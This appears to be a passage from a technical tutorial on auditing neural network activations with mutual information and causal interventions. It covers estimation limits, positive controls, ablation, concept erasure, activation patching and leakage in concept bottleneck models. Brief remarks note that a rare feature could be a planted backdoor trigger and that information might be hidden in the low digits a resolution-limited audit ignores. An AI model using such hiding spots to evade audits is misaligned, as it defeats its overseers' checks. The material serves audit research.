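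They also compared several intervals on 100,000 simulated examples with a true mutual information of 0.105 bits:

| Method | 95% interval (bits) |
|---|---|
| Simple guaranteed interval | −0.047 to 0.256 |
| Guaranteed interval that uses the observed table | 0.053 to 0.157 |
| Method that is only conjectured to be valid | 0.087 to 0.124 |
| Approximate best possible | 0.101 to 0.108 |

For a two-by-two table, a simpler method often gives a much tighter upper limit. The auditor computes a 97.5% exact binomial interval for the share of yeses with the feature on and another for the share with it off, then converts the most extreme combination into bits. For the 52–48 table, the upper limit is about 0.05 bits if the feature is on for half of all prompts.

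### Why continuous representations have no such upper limit

For a continuous feature, no method can give a useful upper limit on the mutual information without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into a million equal intervals. We toss a coin once for each interval to decide whether the model answers yes or no for all values in it. The feature then determines the answer, and the mutual information is almost exactly one bit.

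In a sample of 200 prompts, the probability that at least two fall in the same interval is at most 200 × 199/(2 × 1,000,000), or about 2%. If no two share an interval, every answer in the sample comes from its own coin toss, exactly as it would if the feature and the answer were independent.

Any method whose upper limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution must give a limit of about one bit at least 95% of the time on samples from the million-interval table. Since these samples differ from independent data at most 2% of the time, the method must also give a limit of about one bit at least 93% of the time when the feature is unrelated to the answer. This limit is useless, because the auditor knew before collecting any data that the mutual information could not exceed the answer's entropy. More prompts do not help, because the intervals can always be made narrower.

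*On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that mutual information cannot, in general, be estimated accurately from samples. It also explains why this does not contradict published confidence bounds for neural estimators. Those bounds assume a fixed distribution, and the number of examples they require depends on that distribution, which the auditor does not know.

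Lower limits do not have this problem, although McAllester and Stratos showed that they cannot be very large. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) describes the same asymmetry for other properties of an unknown distribution. For example, data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three, because further peaks could be too narrow to show up in the sample.

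A test can miss strong dependence that is visible on a scatterplot. In *BET on Independence*, Zhang (2016) constructs a series of patterns that begins with a single X-shaped cross filling a square. At each later level, the crosses halve in width and quadruple in number, so the fourth level has 64. The two coordinates of a point on these crosses are strongly dependent at every level. With 20,000 points, the fourth-level pattern is still visible on a scatterplot, but many common tests had almost no power to detect the dependence. Zhang also proves that for any test and any sample size, there is some strong dependence that the test detects at a rate barely above its false-positive rate.

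The practical solution is to state the resolution at which dependence is tested. Zhang writes each variable as a binary number and tests for dependence among the leading digits only. Three digits per variable give an eight-by-eight table, so the methods for finite categories apply. *The Binary Expansion Randomized Ensemble Test (BERET)* (2019) notes that looking at more digits reduces power, because the test has to correct for searching over more scales. Any upper limit then applies only to the rounded feature. This seems acceptable if the concern is that later layers or a human reader might use the feature at that precision. It would be less convincing if somebody might have deliberately hidden information in the last digits.

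A full activation vector causes the same problem at ordinary precision. With 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the vectors are all far apart, so the sample cannot exclude a rule that gives each region of the space its own answer.

Conditional tests also face the limit that Shah and Peters proved. For tests on two binary time series, *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (2026) proves a separate limit. Any test whose power approaches 100% against every dependence must keep giving false positives for some independent series, even if both series are stationary.

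### Rare outcomes

Even an accurate estimate can be misleading if it is small because the target itself has little entropy. If a model shows a dangerous behaviour once in 1,000 prompts, the entropy of that behaviour is

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 = 0.0114 bits

A feature that predicts the behaviour perfectly therefore has only 0.0114 bits of mutual information with it. The feature in the running example predicts its target far less well, but has nearly six times as much mutual information with that target.

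Dividing each mutual information by its target's entropy makes the two comparable. The perfect predictor carries 100% of the information about its target, and the feature in the running example carries 6.6%. A less precise warning feature might be on for ten prompts in 1,000, including the one with the dangerous behaviour. Its mutual information is 0.0067 bits, or 59% of the target's entropy.

A rare behaviour may also be missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos prove that an event with a probability of 1/N is absent from N examples at least a quarter of the time. A behaviour with a frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 prompts. If it is absent, the target is constant, so the estimate is zero and the p-value is 1 for any feature.

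The auditor can avoid this by collecting, say, 100 prompts that triggered the behaviour and 100 that did not. If the warning feature is on for all of the first group and one of the second, the estimate is 0.96 bits. The permutation test remains valid as long as the auditor selected prompts only by whether the behaviour occurred. But the estimate now describes the balanced sample, so the auditor should not report it as the mutual information in ordinary use.

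A rare feature has the same problem. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a feature that is on once in 1,000 prompts can share at most 0.0114 bits with any other variable. If the model answers yes whenever that feature is on and half the time otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.001 bits. Such a feature could be the trigger of a planted backdoor.

### Combinations and small groups

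A feature with no information of its own can still be decisive in combination with another, as in the earlier example of an answer that is yes when exactly one of two units is on. This combination is called an exclusive-or. If the two units, T and Z, are each on half the time, independently of each other, then

I(T;Y) = 0, I(Z;Y) = 0, I(T,Z;Y) = 1 bit

The same can happen with more variables. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of ten units are on, any nine of them carry no information about it. Testing units one at a time can therefore find nothing in a layer that determines the answer. Testing all pairs of 131,072 units takes 8.6 billion tests, and all triples about 375 trillion. A probe on the whole layer avoids this enumeration, but it can find the information only if it can represent the combination, and a linear probe cannot represent an exclusive-or.

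Averaging over prompts can hide a dependence in a similar way. Suppose 1% of prompts are in Welsh, and for those prompts the feature determines a balanced yes-or-no answer, while for all others it is unrelated to the answer. Over the whole sample, the answers for a given feature value split 50.5–49.5, and the mutual information is 0.00007 bits. A test on pooled prompts would need about 78,500 of them for 80% power, whereas a test on ten Welsh prompts, five with the feature on, would give a p-value of about 0.008. The conditional mutual information given the language is larger, at 0.01 bits, but still small because it averages over all prompts. An auditor concerned about a particular group should test that group separately.

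A larger sample does not help if the prompts never vary the relevant factor. If the auditor had used only English prompts, the data would not show the dependence, and 20,000 prompts would produce a very precise estimate of zero. The power calculation does not detect this problem, because it describes the distribution the prompts came from rather than the prompts people will give the model in use. Conditioning on the whole input calls for the same caution, because it makes the result zero by construction.

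### A planted signal that estimators mostly missed

*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* by Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi provides the clearest evidence on how neural estimators fail with large activation vectors. They study protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. The effect of one mutation on a protein often depends on which other mutations are present, which biologists call epistasis, just as the effect of T on the exclusive-or depends on Z.

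An earlier study by the group asked whether the later layers of the model ESM-2 lose information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about single mutations and pairs. The data covered 149,361 variants of a small protein with mutations at four positions. The first run gave a contrast of −0.107, which suggested a faster loss. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and its sign depended on how the researchers formed the shuffled pairs for evaluation.

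The new study separates several sources of this instability:

- **Runs:** for the same layer and the same set of mutated positions, two runs differed by about 0.08 to 0.09 nats on average. In one case, the same code and seed gave −0.06 nats in one run and +0.62 in the other. Rerunning that case on two different computers reproduced one value on each.
- **Pairing:** evaluating the same trained critics with a different scheme for shuffled pairs raised the estimates by 0.30 to 0.35 nats. The average estimates at one late layer were between 0.66 and 1.21 nats, so this shift is large.
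- **Seeds:** InfoNCE gave contrasts of −0.116, 0.041 and 0.091 with three random seeds, so the direction of the effect depended on the seed.
- **Choice of statistic:** the original contrast divided each final-layer estimate by the highest estimate in any layer, which is itself noisy. Comparing plain averages at a fixed layer was far more stable. MINE, SMILE and a variant of MINE with bounded scores then agreed in sign across all three seeds.

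A stable estimate can still be far too low. The researchers planted an artificial signal with known mutual information along one direction in random noise, using 5,120 and 4,096 dimensions to match two other protein models. Each estimator had to find that direction from 7,352 training examples. A control critic instead received each example's position along the true direction, a single number. The table shows the estimates, averaged over three repetitions, and their percentages of the true value.

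| Dimensions | True value (nats) | MINE, SMILE and bounded variant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 0.59 | 0.12–0.13 (20–22%) | 0.55 (93.3%) |
| 5,120 | 0.35 | 0.04–0.05 (11–14%) | 0.37 (108%) |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.14–0.17 (24–29%) | 0.58 (98.7%) |
| 4,096 | 0.35 | 0.03–0.04 (10–12%) | 0.33 (94%) |

The control shows that the signal was recoverable from that number of examples. It does not show why the other estimators fell short, because it differed from them in two ways. It was given the direction, and its input had one dimension instead of thousands. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test intermediate dimensions, which would have separated the two explanations.

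The estimators picked up some of the signal. When there was no signal, their estimates were within about 0.001 nats of zero, so even 0.04 nats stood out, and the stronger signal always gave the higher average. The researchers counted them as failures because they required every estimate to exceed its null value by at least 0.05 nats, and 14 of the 18 estimates for the weaker signal did not. A test for the presence of dependence might still have succeeded, but an auditor who took 0.04 nats to mean that little information was present would have underestimated the amount by a factor of about nine.

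The artificial data contain no activations from a protein model, so they can't be used to measure how much information those models have. A separate check applied ridge regression, a linear method with no randomness in its training, to the models' real representations. It explained about 99% of the variance in the effects of single mutations and about 85% for interactions among four mutations. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of dependence, but not a score near zero as evidence against it, because the dependence could be nonlinear.

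They also found that one test in their earlier validation could not have failed. The test was meant to confirm that the method reports no difference between interaction orders when none exists, but it permuted only four labels, so its p-value could not be lower than 1/3. They replaced it with a test that could have failed, using 20 simulated data sets per scenario. The new test gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.93, which supported the same conclusion.

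### Positive controls

A planted signal is a positive control, a dependence that the auditor knows to be present and uses to check that the audit can find it. The injected links between learning agents in an earlier section served this purpose. For an audit of activations, an auditor can leave the activations unchanged and construct an artificial target:

1. Choose a random direction in the activation space and record whether each example lies above or below the median along it.
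2. Create an artificial answer that agrees with this record 60% of the time, which plants about 0.029 bits.
3. Run the whole audit on the artificial answer, with the same prompts, estimator, data split and number of shuffles, and without giving it the direction.
4. Repeat with many directions and count how often the audit detects the dependence.

The result measures power without relying on the chi-squared approximation, which is unavailable for most probes and critics. If the audit detects all 20 planted signals, the auditor can be 95% confident that its power for signals of this kind is at least 86%. If it detects only 5, a null result on the real target is only weak evidence against dependences of that strength.

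A control shows only that the test can detect dependences like the one the auditor planted. In the protein study, InfoNCE consistently recovered a strong artificial signal, but its contrast still changed sign between seeds on the weaker real data. The planted signal should therefore have a strength close to the margin and be as hard to find as the real one might be. If the auditor is concerned about combinations of features, at least some controls should use an exclusive-or of two directions. A random direction may also be harder or easier to find than the directions a trained network uses, so a useful additional control is a real property that the network is known to represent, such as the language of the prompt.

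### Wording a null result

For a full activation vector, the auditor has no useful upper limit on mutual information to report. The most the auditor can say is that a named kind of probe did not predict the target, and that the same procedure found planted signals of a stated kind and strength. For a single on-or-off feature and a yes-or-no answer, the claim can be stronger, because the table has only four cells. Suppose the auditor tests 20,000 prompts and the feature is on for half of them. The strongest justified statement would then look like this:

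> "We sampled 20,000 prompts independently from the model's medical queries. The answer was yes on 50.2% of the prompts where the feature was on and 49.8% of those where it was off. With 95% confidence, the mutual information between this feature and the answer on such queries is below 0.0002 bits out of a possible 1, which is under the margin of 0.0003 bits we set in advance. The same procedure detected 81 of 100 planted dependences of 0.0003 bits. We make no claim about other kinds of prompts, particular groups within these, or this feature in combination with others."

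## Whether the model uses the information

A feature can be related to the model's answer without helping to produce it. The topic may influence both, as in the earlier example with topics A and B, or the feature may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Suppose two units are on for exactly the same prompts, but the later layers have connections to only one of them. Both units have 0.066 bits of mutual information with the answer, and every test described so far gives them the same p-value. Only switching off the connected unit changes the model's answers.

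### Properties that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed early on that networks carry information their task doesn't require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they used only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help with the judgement. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

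Ravichander and colleagues then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense using each encoder's sentence vectors. The probe's training and test sentences shared no tense-bearing words, so memorising words could not help. For one encoder, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the encoder had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses, against 50% for guessing. They repeated the test for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. Across four encoders and three properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than 3 percentage points between the two kinds of encoder training.

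Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%. Even then, past-tense and mixed training gave nearly the same accuracy.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, regardless of the right answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, though its accuracy was lower when the network was smaller.

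These results show that a task did not require a property, not that the property had no influence. For example, an encoder trained only on past-tense pairs might still react to a present-tense sentence.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct case of unused information. On trials where a language model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its last layer identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. A permutation test on those trials would detect a strong dependence between the activations and the correct answer, even though the model never gave that answer.

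### Causes that carry no information

A feature can also affect a model's answer while having no mutual information with it in the audited data. Suppose a model answers yes to 30% of prompts when a feature is off and to 90% when it is on. If the feature is off for all 200 audited prompts, its mutual information with the answer is zero. If it were on for half the prompts, the mutual information would be 0.30 bits. In both cases, switching the feature on raises the rate of yes answers by 60 percentage points.

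A feature's effects can also cancel out. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the model's score for "yes" and activates a later unit that subtracts 2. The score is 0 whether the feature is on or off. On the usual logistic scale, that means a 50% chance of yes in both cases, so the mutual information between the feature and the answer is zero. Switching the feature off doesn't reveal its influence either, because the later unit then switches off too. To see the influence, the auditor has to keep the later unit off while the feature is on. The score then becomes 2, and the chance of yes rises to 88%.

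A link through the topic can hide an effect in the same way. Suppose a feature raises the share of yes answers from 10% to 40% in topic A and from 60% to 90% in topic B. It is on for 80 of the 100 prompts in topic A and 20 of the 100 in topic B. The model answers yes to 32 + 18 = 50 of the 100 prompts with the feature on and to 2 + 48 = 50 of the 100 with it off. The mutual information between the feature and the answer is therefore exactly zero, yet switching the feature off everywhere would reduce the number of yes answers from 100 to 70. A test within topics could detect the dependence, which is 0.054 bits, but only if the auditor had recorded the topic.

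### Deleting a direction

To find out whether the model uses T, the auditor can change T while the model runs and see whether the output changes. The most common version, called ablation, deletes the direction that a probe has found. If h is the activation vector and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·w) w

and lets the later layers continue from there.

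In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a probe that reads truthfulness from the Gemma-2-9B-Instruct language model. They split the activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them both by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction and by how strongly a small change in it would move the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and deleting 54 changed it for 27%. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed the answer for about 6%, and deleting random features changed it for 1%.

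Part of this contrast is expected, because the shared features were selected for their effect on the output. The contrast was also smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and deleted them on the other half. Still, a feature's weight in the probe was clearly a poor predictor of its effect on the model.

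Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared the damage from deleting a probe's direction with the damage from deleting random directions in the same layer. Jiang calculated the p-value as in a permutation test, with 500 random directions in place of the shuffles, so it could not fall below 0.002. After correction for eight tests, every p-value was at most 0.02. Deleting a random direction may do little damage if the activations hardly vary along it, so Jiang also picked 200 directions with about as much variance as the probe's. Deleting the probe's direction did more damage than deleting any of these 200 in all four cases.

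This comparison tests, without shuffling the data, the null hypothesis that the probe's direction affects the model's behavior no more than a random direction does. Rejecting it shows that the model is sensitive to the probe's direction, but not that the model depends on the information the probe reads there.

Jiang illustrates the difference with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy falls sharply if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. In both cases, a newly trained probe can still read y perfectly from the second copy. So the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model could do the task without y.

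The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang trained 60 small networks on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and composing permutations. In 58 of them, a probe refitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of its original accuracy. Jiang therefore recommends refitting the probe before interpreting any ablation, which requires only one more fit.

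### Erasing a whole concept

If one deletion leaves the information in place, the auditor can repeat the deletion. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They erased a property such as part of speech from the representation, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its word predictions changed. They found that a high probing score did not mean the model used the property for its predictions.

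In Jiang's networks, erasing the whole subspace led to the opposite conclusion from deleting single directions. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Erasing the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The contrast may depend on the procedure, because deleting single directions on parity caused larger drops, of 19% and 32%, in the comparison with variance-matched directions.

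Erasure can also do too much damage or stop too early. On bracket depth, Jiang's procedure deleted 100 of 128 directions, the maximum it allowed, and deleting 100 random directions was also harmful. With only 32 deletions, a transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. In pretrained models with 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the cap. Jiang also found one network that still solved the task after 23 deletions had made its parity information linearly unreadable. It may have used a nonlinear encoding, which this kind of erasure does not remove.

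Later methods aim to remove a property while changing less. *LEACE* (2023) uses a formula to erase all linearly readable information about a property in one step. In BERT, INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. With LEACE, erasing part of speech mattered mainly in layer 11, although linear probes read it best in earlier layers, so evidently a model does not always depend on a property most in the layer where it is easiest to read.

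*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three erasure methods (INLP, LEACE and mean projection) using two controls. One control deletes random directions instead of the property, to check that the damage is specific to the property. The other gives the model the true labels after the erasure, to check that it recovers. In two of three cases, random deletions hurt the model more than INLP did, so INLP's damage was no evidence that the property mattered. This did not happen with LEACE or mean projection.

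Complete erasure is harder to define when properties are correlated. Guerner, Svete and colleagues, in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give the example of a model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, with "walk" making up 30% of occurrences and "go" 70%. Suppose one direction encodes grammatical number and another encodes the verb. After the auditor deletes the number direction completely, the verb still carries 0.88 bits about number, so a refitted probe would succeed even though the deletion worked as intended. Removing those 0.88 bits would require deleting the verb as well. Jiang's check is therefore probably too strict for natural text, where many properties are correlated.

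Guerner and colleagues avoid the correlation by taking the number part of the representation from one context and the rest from another, independently chosen context. This measures what each part contributes by itself, but it creates combinations the model would never produce on its own.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping, also called activation patching, replaces an activation with one that the model produced on a different input. The auditor runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the activation, then runs it on another prompt with a different answer and inserts the stored activation. The result is usually the share of the gap that the swap closes:

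recovery = (score after swap − score without swap) / (clean score − score without swap)

All three scores are for the clean prompt's answer. In a Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, Jiang swapped the vector at the position where the model gives its answer, one layer before the end, and recovered 97.5% of the gap. That vector is therefore nearly enough to determine the output. But the swap replaced everything in the vector, so it can't show which property mattered.

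Swapping only the part that encodes one property is more specific. However, Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that such a swap can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. It then looks as if the model had been using the property, even though it normally reaches its answer by a different route.

Ablating a unit by setting it to zero can change its value more than swapping in its value for an opposite statement would. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these interventions on a common scale for pairs of true and false statements. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. If a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to 3 is a dose of −1, but setting it to 0 is a dose of −4,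 far outside the range between the two statements. An ablation that seems only to remove information may therefore push the model strongly towards the opposite answer.

### Backup pathways and counterweights

Ablation can also miss a unit's role when another part of the network does the same job. Suppose the model answers yes when unit A or unit B is on, and the two are always on together. Switching off either one alone changes no answers, but switching off both turns every yes into a no. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and consider it a central problem for causal methods in interpretability. An auditor who suspects overdetermination should ablate groups of units with similar activity as well as single units.

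Networks can also appear to repair themselves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described language models in which knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several models and on text from their whole training distribution, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from units that were active all along. They asked four language models to judge factual statements as true or false. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer. Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the core's signal even in the untouched model.

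This looks like repair, even though no component has to detect the damage or replace the core's contribution. Suppose the core adds 5 to the score for the right answer, and a counterweight that responds to the core subtracts 2, leaving 3. If the auditor removes the core's signal, the counterweight stops subtracting, and the score falls to 0. The score drops by only 3, although the core was contributing 5.

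Ahmad and colleagues present this as the explanation for self-repair in general, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They chose the directions because they were associated with words about truth, and tested the idea on one task and on one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. Some of the self-repair that other researchers have observed could still be genuine redundancy, as with units A and B.

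### What randomising the variable adds

In ordinary data, T never varies for a given prompt, so I(T;Y|X) is zero when X is the whole prompt. An intervention avoids this by giving T two values on the same prompt.

Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026), in *From Association to Decision Value*, studied a program that steers a simulated four-legged robot. They queried it twice in each situation, with the same camera view and history but with two goals that required opposite turns, and recorded how often its first response changed. If the program is deterministic and the two goals are equally likely, then

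I(response; goal | situation) = share of situations in which the response changes

When the two responses differ, someone who doesn't know the goal has 1 bit of uncertainty, because both responses are equally likely, and learning the goal removes it. When the responses are the same, there is no uncertainty to remove, so learning the goal provides 0 bits. The average over situations is therefore the share of situations in which the response changed.

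The same algebra applies if an auditor runs a deterministic model twice on each prompt, once with a feature turned on and once with it turned off. If 30 of 200 answers change, the feature has 0.15 bits of conditional mutual information with the answer under this intervention. The table applies this to the earlier examples, assuming that turning the feature on never changes a yes to a no.

| Example | Observed mutual information | Answers that change | Information under intervention |
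|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drives both feature and answer | 0.066 bits | 0% | 0 bits |
| Feature never on in the audit | 0 bits | 60% | 0.60 bits |
| Topic hides the feature's effect | 0 bits | 30% | 0.30 bits |
| Later unit cancels the feature | 0 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

In the first three rows, observation is misleading about the feature's total effect, and the intervention corrects the error. In the last row the total effect really is zero, and detecting the two paths would require a further intervention on the later unit.

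The identity fails if the answers are random. A model that gave each of two answers with probability 1/2, regardless of the feature, would change its answer on half the prompts, although the true information is zero. The auditor can prevent this by always taking the model's most likely answer. The identity also requires the two settings to be equally common. If the feature is on in only 10% of runs, each prompt whose answer changes contributes 0.47 bits instead of 1.

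The rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Thirty changes from no to yes give 0.15 bits, and so do fifteen changes in each direction, which leave the overall share of yeses the same. Serikbayev and colleagues had a similar problem, because a response can change and still be wrong for both goals. When they added the rate to a model that predicts how well robots learn from the program's demonstrations, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

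Their intervention only changed an instruction, which is ordinary for such a system. Forcing an internal feature on for a prompt where it would otherwise be off may put the model in a state it never enters on its own. The identity still holds then, but the information it measures may have little to do with how the model normally works.

### When to observe and when to intervene

Observational tests require few model runs. Running a model on 200 prompts provides the activations for every test in the earlier sections, and an auditor can apply those tests to stored recordings without access to the model. Switching off 131,072 units one at a time on the same prompts would take about 26 million further runs. The activations are also recorded without intervening on the model, so the results describe how it behaves on those prompts.

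Claiming that a model uses the information requires an intervention, but the auditor should check that the intervention hasn't broken the model. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, that deleting the shared features removed only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average, and that the model's output probabilities changed little. Such checks can detect severe damage, but a model may still answer fluently after an intervention puts it in a state it would never reach by itself.

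As a compromise, the auditor can search with observational tests and intervene only on the units they find. This separates used information from by-products, but it misses features that are never on or whose effect the topic hides. The auditor can look for some of these with the gradient ranking that Tiwari and colleagues used. One backward pass per prompt estimates how a small change in each feature, including those that are off, would change the output. The estimate may not hold for large changes, so the auditor still has to test the highest-ranked features by intervening on them.

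## Published audits and what they found

Researchers have applied these methods, or parts of them, to networks that may hold information they should not have. Some are supposed to use only concepts that people have named. Others may have been trained on a benchmark's questions, or may still contain material their developers tried to remove.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as whether a skin lesion has streaks, and then predicts a label, such as melanoma, from those concepts alone. A doctor can check the concepts and correct a wrong one. But in many of these models, the second step receives each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and training can put other information into that number, which researchers call leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "streaks", but the difference between them may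 encode something else about the image.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does, and in interconcept leakage, it carries more information about the other concepts than the true concept does. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts cover, so the model may encode the spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread.

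In the terms of an audit, T is the learned score ĉ, Y is the label and Z is the true concept c. The score for concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y))

The score for interconcept leakage compares each pair of concepts i and j in the same way:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities with KSG, the nearest-neighbour method, and average them over concepts. They first checked the scores on "hard" models. In these models, the two steps are trained separately and the first passes on only a yes or no for each concept, so there is no leakage. Both scores were close to zero. An older measure, which trains small networks to predict one concept from another's score, was well above zero on the same models.

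In their second check, they intervened by replacing all predicted concepts with the true ones, then measured how far the model's accuracy fell short of what a second step trained on true concepts could achieve. A model that relies on leaked information should fall well short. On images of simple shapes, two models both had a label accuracy of 96.5% and a concept accuracy of about 99%, but one fell short by 14 percentage points and the other by none. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was significant on all eight. For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five.

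The weakest step is the subtraction, because the difference between I(ĉ;Y) and I(c;Y) is not the conditional mutual information. Suppose half of patients have a high-grade tumour, half, independently, have a cancer that has spread, and doctors recommend chemotherapy only for patients with both. Grade and spread then each have 0.31 bits of mutual information with the recommendation. If the model's "grade" score actually records the spread, the difference is zero and CTL indicates no leakage, although I(T;Y|Z) is 0.5 bits. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the error in this extreme case, but a score that mixes grade and spread could be harder to catch.

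The normalisation of ICL also assumes that a variable's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, which is true for variables with a few discrete values but not for continuous scores.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the conditional quantity directly:

I(Y;ĉ|c) = H(Y|c) − H(Y|ĉ,c)

Here c stands for all the true concepts together, so information about another named concept no longer counts as leakage. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts, then subtract the second classifier's cross-entropy from the first's. Each cross-entropy tends to overestimate its entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low, and some of their estimates were negative. The estimate can also be positive without any leakage if the first classifier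 fails to use all the information the true concepts carry about the label, which is also a problem for conditional probing.

In experiments on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, the measure's estimates generally fell as leakage fell, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. But every level included some leakage, so these experiments do not show that the estimate reaches zero when there is none.

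A permutation test could supply that missing reference point, but an auditor would have to model the learned scores given the true concepts and redraw them, as in the conditional randomization test. Shuffling scores among examples with the same true concepts wouldn't work, because even fifty yes-or-no concepts, the smaller number in these experiments, allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so hardly any two examples would match.

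### Do the models use what leaks?

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which a known rule sorts cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. In one experiment they rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no, which left the model's answers unchanged but removed anything encoded in the decimals.

Accuracy fell about as much when an automated process had chosen or labelled the concepts as when the researchers inserted the dataset's own concept labels. For the standard model with machine-labelled concepts, inserting those labels wherever the model was uncertain lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Inserting them raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when the concepts were those used in the true rule.

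Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models trained on automated concepts rely on leakage. Because the rounding is an intervention, it provides evidence that the models use the leaked information. But it also removes legitimate information about how confident the model is that a concept is present, which may explain part of the fall.

Their results for an energy-based model, which trains concept detection and label prediction jointly, show how a leakage score could mislead. Before anyone corrects a concept, this model predicts the label from its encoding of the image, not from its concept outputs. With machine-labelled concepts, its accuracy was 83.8% without corrections and 66.2% when the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot. A leakage score computed from the concept outputs could be close to zero here, even though the model's predictions bypass the concepts. An auditor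 should therefore confirm that T lies on the path to the output before treating a low score as reassuring.

Another model represents each concept by a vector instead of a number. The researchers left some foot types out of the training data and the concept list, then tested whether probes could identify the foot shape from the vectors of robots with the omitted types. A probe trained on these robots was right 99% of the time, while probes trained on robots with familiar foot types were right only 30% to 90% of the time. The vectors contained the information, but not in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could reliably use.

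### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage lacks information needed for its task. When identifying bird species from only 22 concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled activations was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts about equally well.

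Such a hybrid normally responds poorly when people correct its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training objective that penalises wrong label predictions when all the true concepts are inserted. The hybrid's accuracy then improved as people made corrections.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Writing R for the part of the representation outside the concepts, the first is

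I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

so that R supplies what the concepts lack. The second is that whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label stays in the part that a correction changes. He considers the mutual information in the second condition probably intractable to estimate in high dimensions, so the evidence that models meet it is indirect.

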